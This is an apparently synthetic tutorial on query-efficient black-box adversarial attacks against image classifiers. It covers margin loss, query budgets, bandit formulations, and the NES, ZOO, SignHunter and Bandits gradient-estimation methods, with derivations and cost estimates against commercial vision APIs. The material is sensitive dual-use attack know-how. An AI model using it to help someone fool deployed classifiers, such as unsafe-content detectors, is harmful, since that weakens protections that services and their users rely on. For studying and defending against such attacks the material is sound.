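# Query-efficient black-box attacks on image classifiers and the assumptions behind bandit formulations

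## What a query attack is and what a bandit problem is

A black-box query attack changes an image until an image classifier mislabels it. The attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or its gradients, the derivatives that show how each pixel affects the output, and learns about the classifier only by submitting images and reading the answers. The attacker wants to submit few images, so it tries to choose each one well. Several attacks treat that choice as a bandit problem, an older statistical model of repeated choice. The attacker records which changes have worked and favours them in later trials.

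### The classifier, the image and the limit on changes

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Some classifiers return probabilities, which sum to one; a neural network computes these from raw numbers called logits. Many experiments on query attacks use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

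An adversarial example is an image that looks almost like a clean one but gets a different label. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, define an image $x$ as adversarial if $\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon$ and the classifier's label for $x$ differs from its label for $x_0$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and ε is the perturbation limit. The images within the limit form the ε-ball around $x_0$. This definition compares two predictions and doesn't use the true class. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that this hardly matters in practice, because attack experiments start from images that the classifier labels correctly and assume that such a small change doesn't alter the true class.

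The shape of the ball depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values by up to 0.05 each. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, ran attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and with an ℓ2 limit of 5, which allow quite different images. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4, far outside the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 limit of 5 would let the attacker change 25 values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and ε.

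An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular label of the attacker's choosing, which is a stricter demand. For untargeted attacks the common measure of progress is the margin loss,

$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),$$

where $y$ is the true class. Suppose the classifier scores a photograph of a dog as dog 0.62, wolf 0.30 and fox 0.08. The margin loss is 0.32. If a change to the image brings dog down to 0.44 and wolf up to 0.47, the margin loss is −0.03 and the attack has succeeded. In the targeted case the attacker instead minimises the highest other score minus the score of the target class, and success again lies below zero.

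An attack wastes queries if it only lowers the true class's probability and ignores the other classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested this by running Square Attack, which alters random square patches of the image, against the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. Within 15,000 iterations, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss, which always refers to the strongest rival class, and on 85.0% with a loss based only on the true class. The paper's explanation is that the probability taken from the true class scatters over many rivals, so it takes longer for any one of them to overtake the true class.

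Fu and colleagues set out the basic loop of a score-based attack as an algorithm. The attacker starts from the clean image, generates a candidate inside the ε-ball, and submits it to the classifier. The candidate replaces the current image only if its margin loss is lower. The loop stops when the margin loss turns negative or the queries run out. A rejected candidate uses as many queries as an accepted one, so the attack's query efficiency depends heavily on how the attacker generates candidates.

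### What the attacker sees

That loop requires scores. In a score-based attack, a query might return "dog 0.62, wolf 0.30, fox 0.08". In a label-only attack (also called decision-based or hard-label), the same query returns only "dog". Suppose a small change to the image moves the scores to dog 0.50 and wolf 0.42. The score-based attacker sees the margin loss fall from 0.32 to 0.08 and keeps the change. The label-only attacker sees "dog" again and cannot tell whether the change helped.

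Real services have offered both kinds of feedback and something in between. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), Clarifai's detector of unsafe images returned a probability, Google Photos attached labels without scores, and Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores that covered only some of the top classes and did not sum to one.

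This intermediate case, in which the attacker sees the scores of the top few classes, has had little attention. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for it. When they adapted Square Attack to a classifier that reveals only the top class and its score, a label-only attack, which ignores the score, mostly outperformed the adapted attack. The claim in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) that score-based attacks are generally stronger than label-only ones is therefore safest for attackers who see the full list of scores.

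Some attackers also have a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the target, and can compute gradients on it without querying the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and found that the best score-based ones combined queries with a surrogate. These attacks save queries by assuming the attacker has a surrogate, so query counts alone are not enough to rank them against attacks that don't need one.

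### Counting queries

A query consists of submitting one image to the classifier and receiving its answer. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may use to attack one image. Budgets are finite because services limit the rate of requests, many near-identical images arouse suspicion, and queries cost money. At Clarifai's 2018 price of about $2.40 per 1,000 queries, an attack using a million queries would have cost about $2,400. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries and noted that some rival attacks might cost up to $150 per image, equivalent to 100,000 queries.

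An iteration can use more than one query, and papers do not always distinguish the two. SimBA, which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time, may query both signs in one iteration; Tariolle and Yger put its average at 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration. Their budget of 10,000 iterations is therefore about 14,000 to 15,000 queries for SimBA and 10,000 for Square Attack. They also count one query per iteration for the Bandits attack, although the algorithm published in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) evaluates the loss at two points in every round. Readers who compare query counts across papers have to check how each paper counts them.

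Many papers report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only, which creates a subtler problem. Suppose we run two attacks on the same three images with a budget of 10,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 180 |
| Image 3 | fails | 3,000 |
| Mean over successes | 150 | 1,090 |
| Mean with failures counted as 10,000 | about 3,433 | 1,090 |

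B used fewer queries than A on both images that A solved, and it also solved the third. A's mean over successes is still only a seventh of B's, because B's mean includes the hard third image and A's excludes it.

The same thing happens with real data. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) compared NES, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient from random probes, with a bandit attack that carries its estimate from step to step. Under an ℓ∞ limit and a cap of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack on 11.6%. Their averages over successful attacks were close, at 1,735 queries for NES and 1,781 for the bandit attack, but on the images that NES solved, the bandit attack averaged only 1,214. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are roughly 3,570 for NES and 2,730 for the bandit attack.

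Li and colleagues warn that the mean over successes "gives a false sense for low success rate attack methods", and they also report the mean over all images. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the lower mean over successes has the higher mean over all images. Against ResNet-50, with a cap of 2,000 queries, a variant of the bandit attack that also assumes similar gradients at neighbouring pixels averaged 409 queries over successes, and their own attack averaged 427. Over all images, the bandit variant averaged 648 and their attack 481, because the variant succeeded on 84.9% of images and their attack on 96.6%.

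Counting each failure as the maximum number of queries is an imperfect fix because the result then depends on that maximum. With a budget of 2,000 in the example above, B would also fail on the third image, and the averages would be almost equal, at about 767 for A and 757 for B. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that once failures count as 10,000, any attack with a success rate below 50% has a median of exactly 10,000. A median over successes alone can also rise when an attack improves. In one of Tariolle and Yger's tests, it rose from 335 to 756 iterations while the success rate rose from 85% to 98%, because the newly solved images were hard. The most informative report is probably the whole curve of success rate against query budget or, failing that, the success rate at a stated budget next to any average.

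### The bandit problem

In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a bandit problem as a game between a learner and an environment, played in rounds. In each round the learner chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. The learner never finds out what rewards the other arms would have given in that round. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

Take three slot machines that pay one coin with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The player does not know these numbers and has 100 rounds. A simple strategy, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls explore-first, is to try every machine equally often and then stay with the one that paid best. Ten tries each take 30 rounds and bring in 13 coins on average. If the player then settles on the 0.6 machine, the other 70 rounds bring 42 more, for a total of 55. Someone who knew the best machine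 from the start would have expected 60. The shortfall of 5 coins is the regret. With $\mu^*$ for the mean reward of the best arm and $\mu_{i(t)}$ for that of the arm played in round $t$, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{i(t)}\right].$$

Ten tries can easily make the worse of two machines look better when they differ by only 0.1. A player who settles on the 0.5 machine expects 48 coins in all, a regret of 12. More exploration makes that mistake rarer but uses more rounds on poor machines, and bandit algorithms are largely ways of balancing these two effects.

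The example assumed that the machines never change. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) states the assumption in full: every arm pays from a fixed distribution, each reward is independent of the earlier ones, and playing one arm does not affect the others. Such rewards are called stationary. Now suppose the rewards vary slowly, with the best machine's chance of paying falling by 0.001 per round after round 30. By round 100 it is 0.53, still the highest, so the record from the exploration phase still points to the right machine. If the chance instead falls by 0.01 per round, the machine drops to the level of the 0.5 machine after ten rounds and pays nothing by round 90, but a player who trusts the old record keeps playing it. One remedy is forgetting, which means giving old observations less weight or none, though this leaves the player with fewer observations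 to rely on.

Sometimes the player can observe features that help predict a change in a machine's payout, such as a lamp that tends to glow before the machine pays. These features are called context, and a learner that uses them is solving a contextual bandit problem. In an image attack, the context of an arm might be the contrast within the part of the picture that the arm would alter.

In another version, the adversarial bandit problem, an opponent sets the rewards as the game goes on. "Adversarial" here describes where the rewards come from and has nothing to do with adversarial images. *Prior Convictions* uses a formulation of this kind, in which the loss may change arbitrarily between rounds and the learner is compared with the best single action in hindsight. Attacks on bandit algorithms, in which someone tampers with the rewards to mislead the learner, are a separate subject.

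Now let the three arms be three blocks of the dog photograph. Playing an arm means brightening that block by ε and submitting the result, and the reward is the fall in the margin loss. The attacker brightens the block over the dog's head, and the margin loss drops from 0.32 to 0.20, a reward of 0.12. Playing the same arm again would earn no reward, despite its good record, because the block's pixels are already at the perturbation limit. The rewards for the other two blocks may also have changed, because the classifier's scores depend on the whole image. Playing a slot machine with stationary rewards doesn't affect its later payouts, whereas each successful move here changes the image on which later rewards depend.

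Attacks that learn from their own history have to assume that past rewards still describe the current image well enough after such changes. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Their attack counts how often each kind of step has lowered the loss since the start of the run, and they assume that past steps can guide the current one "to a certain degree". Whether the bandit method is worth using depends on how large that degree is and how many steps it lasts.

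## Estimating the gradient from returned scores

A black-box attacker can't compute the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image helps most. One family of score-based attacks estimates the gradient from the returned scores and follows that estimate to choose the next image.

### Following the gradient, and the price of measuring it

Write $F(x)$ for the quantity the attacker wants to increase. In an untargeted attack this can be the negative of the margin loss, and in a targeted attack the probability of the target class. Projected gradient ascent repeats the update

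$$x_t = \Pi\left(x_{t-1} + \eta\, s_t\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the direction of the step, $\eta$ is its size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point of the ε-ball if the step has left it. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best $s_t$ is the gradient divided by its length. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sign of each gradient component, because each pixel value can move by the full $\eta$ whatever the others do. Suppose the gradient over three pixel values is (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and $\eta$ is 0.01. The ℓ∞ step is then (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and $F$ rises by about 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.0042. A single step of this kind with $\eta$ = ε is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

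A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient but can measure a slope. Submitting $x$ and a slightly shifted image $x + \delta v$ gives

$$\frac{F(x + \delta v) - F(x)}{\delta} \approx v^\top \nabla F(x),$$

the rate at which $F$ changes along $v$. This is the method of finite differences. For a smooth $F$ and a $v$ of length one, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, bound the error by $\tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A smaller $\delta$ therefore gives a better approximation, up to a point. Any rounding or noise in the scores also gets divided by $\delta$. If a service rounds $F$ to four decimal places and $\delta$ is 0.001, rounding alone can shift the measured slope by 0.1.

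To get the whole gradient this way, the attacker submits $x$ once, then once more for each coordinate with only that coordinate shifted. Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 coordinates, so one gradient estimate requires 268,204 queries. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, a single step would cost about $400. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries would cover less than 4% of the coordinates.

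### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that uses finite differences but makes each update without estimating the full gradient. It estimates each slope as $(F(x + he_i) - F(x - he_i))/2h$, where $e_i$ changes only coordinate $i$. The error of this symmetric estimate shrinks with $h^2$, but each slope takes two queries, and a full gradient would take 536,406. ZOO instead picks 128 coordinates at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, updates those coordinates and picks again.

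The attack also searches a smaller space by adjusting a 32 × 32 colour image, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarging it by interpolation to cover the photograph. If progress stalls, it can move to a 64 × 64 grid and then to 128 × 128. On these larger grids, it samples more coordinates from regions where the pixel values have changed most so far. This is an early example of an attack using its own history to choose its queries.

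Chen and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 150 ImageNet images, using only the 32 × 32 grid and at most 1,500 iterations, and it succeeded on 88.9% of them. They point out that the attack measures 192,000 slopes in 1,500 iterations, fewer than the image has coordinates. But measuring those slopes required up to 384,000 queries, more than it would take to estimate one full gradient with one-sided differences. The measurements were more useful on the smaller grid because the attack could visit each of its 3,072 coordinates about 62 times.

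A small grid can also rule out every solution. On one photograph of a bagel, the untargeted attack failed at 32 × 32. Chen and colleagues then tried the harder task of making the classifier label the bagel a grand piano. With the growing grid, ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without it, the attack did not succeed within 20,000 iterations. Sampling coordinates uniformly delayed the first success to iteration 17,403, but a single image is weak evidence of the average benefit.

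The same test exposed a problem with reusing old slope estimates. ZOO uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each coordinate's past slopes. Once the attack had succeeded and only needed to make the change less visible, those averages kept pushing the image towards the piano class. Chen and colleagues suspected that the averages were out of date, because with so many coordinates, each is updated only rarely. Resetting them lowered the final ℓ2 distortion slightly, from 3.48 to 3.43.

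### NES: random directions in pairs

The slope along one coordinate gives the attacker no information about the others. A random direction changes every pixel value a little, so the slope along it gives a little information about all of them. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) combined random directions with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, and cut ZOO's mean query count by at least 93%.

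In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas and colleagues took their estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation methods that need no derivatives. The derivation starts by replacing $F$ with its average over random noise around the image,

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\right] = \int F(\theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta,$$

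where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, $\sigma$ is a small constant, and $\pi$ is the density of $\theta = x + \sigma u$. For small $\sigma$, $F_\sigma$ is almost the same as $F$. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density $\pi$, which the attacker knows exactly, so differentiating with respect to $x$ does not require the derivative of $F$. Since $\nabla_x \pi = \pi \nabla_x \log \pi$, and for this density $\nabla_x \log \pi = (\theta - x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$,

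$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\,u\right].$$

The attacker could now draw some random vectors and average $F(x + \sigma u)\,u/\sigma$, but the result would be extremely noisy. The dog photograph had a margin loss of 0.32, so $F(x) = -0.32$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, every term contains $-320u$, which averages to zero only over a huge number of draws. Pairing removes this part. Because $-u$ is as likely as $u$, the attacker can query both and use half the difference:

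$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i.$$

The constant $F(x)$ cancels, and $m$ pairs require $2m$ queries. Each pair contributes approximately $(u_i^\top g)\,u_i$, where $g = \nabla F(x)$ is the true gradient. The inner product of this contribution with $g$ is $(u_i^\top g)^2$, which is never negative, so to first order no pair can point the estimate away from the gradient.

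We can check this by hand with two coordinates. Let $g = (3, 1)$. The direction (1, −1) has slope 2 and contributes (2, −2), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate but still has a positive inner product with $g$. The direction (1, 1) has slope 4 and contributes (4, 4). The average of the two contributions is exactly the gradient, (3, 1), because two perpendicular directions span the plane. In a space with 268,203 dimensions, a few dozen directions span only a tiny fraction of the dimensions.

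Ilyas and colleagues used 50 probes, in 25 pairs, for each estimate and then took an ℓ∞ step along its signs. On 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes and ε = 0.05, the attack reached the target on 99.2%. The median was 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed for one full finite-difference gradient. They report using two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but they did not compare their attack directly with ZOO, which penalises ℓ2 distortion instead of enforcing an ℓ∞ limit. Tu and colleagues measured their query saving of at least fourteenfold against ZOO itself.

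NES has since become a baseline that newer attacks beat. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) compared four attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, and NES had the highest failure rate and the highest average query count on all three.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much error a gradient attack can tolerate. They gave each of 1,000 random ImageNet images a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05, using the true gradient sign for a randomly selected 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the resulting images.

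The 20% figure understates the estimate's accuracy. The other signs were random and half of those are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs matched the gradient. On average, the step achieves a fifth of the first-order increase in loss that a perfect FGSM step would give, because the random signs cancel out. Some of the misclassifications may also come from the noise itself, since randomly shifting every value by 0.05 can confuse a classifier without any gradient information. With these qualifications, the experiment is good evidence that an attack can succeed with a poor gradient estimate.

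In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the test on ImageNet and two sets of smaller images, but with correct signs for the coordinates where the gradient was largest. Correct signs for the top 30% of coordinates were enough to cause about 70% misclassification on all three datasets. They concluded that an attacker should estimate only the gradient's signs. Their attack, SignHunter, starts from a guess, flips the signs of ever smaller groups of coordinates, and keeps each flip that raises the loss.

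Estimating only the signs of the gradient can still take many queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter does at least as well as FGSM after $2^{\lceil \log_2 n + 1 \rceil}$ queries, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. For Inception-v3, that is just over a million queries. Flipping the signs one at a time would take 268,204, the same as finite differences. In practice, SignHunter needs far fewer queries than its bound, because the predicted class usually changes long before all the signs are right.

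### The gradient estimation problem and least squares

Ilyas and colleagues turn this tolerance for error into a precise objective. The gradient estimation problem is to find, from a limited number of queries, a vector $\hat g$ of length one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^\top g\right],$$

where the expectation is over the randomness in the estimation method. The inner product is a natural target because a small step of size $\eta$ along $\hat g$ raises $F$ by about $\eta\,\hat g^\top g$. This fits ℓ2 attacks directly. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of $\hat g$, and an estimate can have a large inner product with $g$ by being right about a few large components while getting many small signs wrong.

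Each measured slope gives one linear equation in the unknown gradient $g$. Together the equations form the system $Ag = y$, where the rows of $A$ are the $k$ query directions and $y$ contains the slopes. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the data. Compressive sensing, a set of methods for systems with too few equations, could narrow them down if the gradient had few important components in some known basis. Ilyas and colleagues tested the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images and found no significant sparsity in the pixel, wavelet or principal component bases.

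Minimum-norm least squares chooses the shortest vector that fits the equations. In the same notation, with the random directions scaled to have length about one, the two estimators are

$$\hat g_{\text{LS}} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^\top y.$$

The least-squares estimate is the projection of $g$ onto the space spanned by the queried directions. The extra factor $(AA^\top)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between directions. Random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $AA^\top$ is close to the identity matrix and the correction has little effect.

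The equivalence theorem in *Prior Convictions* makes this quantitative. With probability at least $1 - p$,

$$\hat g_{\text{LS}}^\top g - \hat g_{\text{NES}}^\top g \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}\,\log^3 \frac{k}{p}}\right)\|g\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The bound does go to zero as $d$ grows with $k$ fixed, but it is very loose for real images. For $d$ = 300,000, the paper evaluates it at $\tfrac{5}{4}\|g\|^2$ with 100 queries and $\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$ with ten. The inner product of a projection of $g$ with $g$ can never exceed $\|g\|^2$, and for 100 random directions it averages only about $0.0003\|g\|^2$. The numerical bound therefore does not establish that NES and least squares perform alike. The looseness enters where the proof bounds $\|Ag\|^2$ by a multiple of $\|g\|^2$, although its typical value is only $(k/d)\|g\|^2$.

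The conclusion still holds. For 100 random directions in 268,203 dimensions, the standard estimate for random matrices gives eigenvalues of $AA^\top$ roughly between 0.96 and 1.04, so the two inner products should differ by only about 4%.

### In what sense the method is optimal

*Prior Convictions* also gives two optimality results for least squares. First, when the slopes contain independent Gaussian noise, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. This result applies only if the attacker measures slopes along at least as many independent directions as there are coordinates, here 268,203. With fewer directions, part of the gradient doesn't affect the measured slopes, so no estimator can be unbiased for every possible gradient. Second, when $k \ll d$, minimum-norm least squares has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measured slopes exactly.

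Cheng and colleagues give a version that is easier to interpret for attacks. Suppose the attacker has measured exact slopes along some set of directions and wants the unit vector with the largest squared cosine with the gradient. (The cosine is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) The best choice is the gradient's projection onto the span of those directions, scaled to length one. The slopes contain no information about the rest of the gradient, so any component outside the span is as likely to hurt as to help, and adding it shortens the part known to help.

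NES is therefore close to the best way to estimate the gradient from the scores returned for a given set of random directions, if the attacker knows nothing else about the gradient. Other attacks could still do better by choosing directions that yield more informative scores, or by reaching a wrong label in fewer queries without estimating gradients at all.

### What 100 random directions are worth

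When the $q$ queried directions are random, Cheng and colleagues show that the expected squared cosine of the best estimate is exactly $q/d$. The reason is symmetry. A random set of directions has no preferred orientation, so on average it captures the same share of the gradient's squared length as any $q$ of the $d$ coordinates would. For 100 directions and an Inception-v3 image, the typical cosine is

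$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{268{,}203}} \approx 0.02.$$

An NES gradient estimate from 25 pairs typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient, so the two are almost perpendicular. A cosine of 0.2 would take about 10,700 directions, and 0.5 would take about 67,000.

NES succeeds because it takes many such steps. The small components along the gradient add up, while the random components mostly cancel. The median run of 11,550 queries used about 5,775 directions. If the gradient had stayed constant, and ignoring the effect of taking signs, an estimate combining all those directions would have had a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the gradient.

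Using more queries per step does not overcome this limit. With the best step size, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine, which grows in proportion to $q$, but so does the number of queries per step. Cheng and colleagues' bound on the total number of queries therefore does not depend on $q$. Their analysis assumes a convex function, and a classifier's loss is not convex, so the bound can guide image attacks but is not guaranteed to hold for them.

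Reducing the dimension can improve the estimate. If the attacker describes the change to the image with a 50 × 50 colour grid, which has 7,500 values, the same 100 directions give a typical cosine of √(100/7,500), or about 0.12, with the part of the gradient that the grid can represent. Multiplying this by the cosine $c$ between that part and the full gradient gives the estimate's cosine with the full gradient. If $c$ were 0.5, the result would be about 0.06, still three times the cosine without the reduction.

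The gain depends entirely on $c$. For a randomly chosen 7,500-dimensional space, $c$ would typically be √(7,500/268,203), or about 0.17, which brings the cosine back to 0.17 × 0.12, or about 0.02. The coarse grid captures more of the gradient than a random space of the same size only because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. The attacker must know or assume this similarity before sending a query.

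A good guess at the gradient's direction helps in a similar way. If the guess has squared cosine $D$ with the gradient, Cheng and colleagues show that measuring the slope along it, together with $q$ random directions perpendicular to it, raises the expected squared cosine to

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1 - D).$$

A guess whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.1 has $D = 0.01$. Measuring the slope along it takes one extra query and contributes as much to the estimate as measuring along about 2,700 random directions. If the guess is useless, the attack loses only that query. The guess could be the gradient of a surrogate model or, if the gradient changes slowly enough, the attack's own estimate from the previous step.

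## Carrying gradient estimates from one step to the next

NES uses a batch of queries to estimate the gradient, updates the image once and then discards the estimate. If the gradient at the new image is similar to the gradient at the old one, the next batch mostly recovers information the attacker already had. The Bandits attack, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Prior Convictions*, keeps a single gradient estimate throughout the attack and updates it with two queries at every step.

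### One round of the attack

The guess is a vector $v$, the latent vector, with one value for each coordinate of the image. The attacker's action in a round is to propose a direction $g$, and the loss for that action is

$$\ell_t(g) = -\nabla F(x_t)^\top \frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

where $F$ is again the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The loss is lowest when $g$ points along the gradient.

The slot-machine player had three arms and could keep a separate record for each. Here every direction in a space of 268,203 dimensions is an arm, so the attacker will practically never play the same one twice, and separate records would be useless. The attacker relies instead on the loss changing smoothly with the direction. Each round tries two directions slightly to either side of $v$ and moves $v$ towards the better one:

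1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length about one and form the candidates $v + \gamma u$ and $v - \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ sets how far they lie from the current guess.
2. Submit the images $x + \delta(v + \gamma u)$ and $x + \delta(v - \gamma u)$, and call the resulting values $F_+$ and $F_-$.
3. Compute the correction $\Delta = \dfrac{F_+ - F_-}{\delta\gamma}\,u$.
4. Update $v$ with $\Delta$.
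5. Move the image by a step $\eta$ along $v$, using $v/\|v\|$ under an ℓ2 limit and the signs of $v$ under an ℓ∞ limit, and bring it back into the ε-ball if it has left.

The pseudocode in *Prior Convictions* has the opposite sign in the third step, which would push the guess away from the gradient. It also moves the image before updating $v$, although $v$ starts at zero and gives no direction for the first move. *bandits.py*, Royal Bank of Canada's implementation in the AdverTorch library, uses the sign and order given here.

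Under an ℓ2 limit, the update is plain addition, $v \leftarrow v + \alpha\Delta$, with a learning rate $\alpha$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every value of $v$ stays between −1 and 1, and the attack uses an exponentiated update. It converts each value to $p = (v+1)/2$, which works like a degree of confidence that the coordinate should go up, and then sets

$$p \leftarrow \frac{p\,e^{\alpha\Delta}}{p\,e^{\alpha\Delta} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha\Delta}}, \qquad v = 2p - 1.$$

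If $\alpha\Delta$ is 0.2 for some coordinate, the update raises $v$ from 0 to about 0.20, but from 0.90 to only about 0.93.

### The guess is a running sum

For small shifts, $F_+ - F_-$ is approximately $2\delta\gamma\,u^\top g$, where $g$ now stands for the true gradient. Both submitted images contain the shift $\delta v$, so its effect cancels. The correction is therefore

$$\Delta \approx 2\,(u^\top g)\,u,$$

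which is the contribution of a single NES pair, apart from a constant. The additive rule sums these contributions from the start of the attack. To this approximation, Bandits under an ℓ2 limit is NES with one pair per step and a total that never resets.

For example, if the gradient is (3, 1), NES measures along both (1, −1) and (1, 1) before moving the image. Bandits first moves the image after measuring along only (1, −1), when its estimate $v$ is (2, −2), ignoring constants, and has the wrong sign in the second coordinate. It moves the image again after measuring along (1, 1), when $v$ is (6, 2) and points exactly along the gradient.

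The exponentiated rule stores the same total in another form, with $v = \tanh(\alpha \sum \Delta)$ for each coordinate. The hyperbolic tangent preserves sign, and an ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of $v$, so the exponentiated and additive rules would move the image identically if they received the same corrections.

If the gradient never changed, the cosine between $v$ and the gradient after $n$ rounds would be about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. For an Inception-v3 image, 1,000 rounds (2,000 queries) would give 0.06, compared with about 0.014 for a single NES estimate from 50 pairs. How much it helps to keep the total therefore depends on how long the gradient stays roughly constant.

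### How alike successive gradients are

To measure how similar gradients are from one attack step to the next, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images, computed the true gradient at each step, and took the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients. With the original NES step size, the cosine similarity was typically about 0.9. This is the main evidence for the time-dependent prior, the expectation that consecutive gradients are similar.

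A cosine similarity of 0.9 between gradients at consecutive steps does not determine the similarity between gradients further apart. If every change is in a new direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the similarity is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it falls below 0.5 after 7 steps and to about 0.1 after 22. But if the gradient consists of a fixed part that supplies 90% of its squared length and a part that is drawn afresh at every step, the similarity is 0.9 even between gradients a thousand steps apart. The similarity would fall fastest if the gradient kept turning the same way, by about 26 degrees per step.

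| Steps apart | Keeps turning the same way | Unrelated turns | Fixed part plus fresh part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 7 | −1.00 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 22 | −0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Part of the real gradient probably does persist from one step to the next. Every image the attack visits lies within ε of the clean photograph, so it still shows the same object and keeps most of the features the classifier uses to recognise it. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their measurement with larger steps and still found significant correlation at an ℓ2 step length of 4.0. Their total ℓ2 limit was 5, so one step of that length covers most of the distance the attack may travel from the clean image.

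The gradient can also turn abruptly if the attack uses the margin loss and the strongest rival class changes, say from wolf to fox, because the loss then depends on a different pair of classes. The NES paths also consist mostly of random movement, because an NES estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. A step that follows the true gradient may change it more than a random step of the same length.

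### Bandits takes different steps from NES

The figure of 0.9 is for NES steps, and Bandits moves the image more often. In the ℓ∞ experiments, NES used 100 queries per step and Bandits used two, so Bandits took 50 times as many steps for the same number of queries. The step size was 0.01 for NES and either 0.01 or 0.005 for Bandits, depending on the version of the paper. Under the ℓ2 limit, NES moved the image by 0.3 every ten queries, while Bandits moved it by 0.5 every two queries, or up to 2.5 every ten.

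The gradient could therefore change much more per query under Bandits. It could also change less, because consecutive Bandits steps point in nearly the same direction, whereas the signs in an NES attack are almost independent from one step to the next. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and steps of 0.01, a pixel value reaches the limit after five steps with the same sign and stays there until its coordinate of $v$ changes sign. If the corrections are mostly noise, the $n$th one reverses roughly $1/(\pi\sqrt{n})$ of the signs, or about 3% after 100 rounds and 1% after 1,000. Late in the attack, the image barely changes from one round to the next, and its gradient presumably barely changes either.

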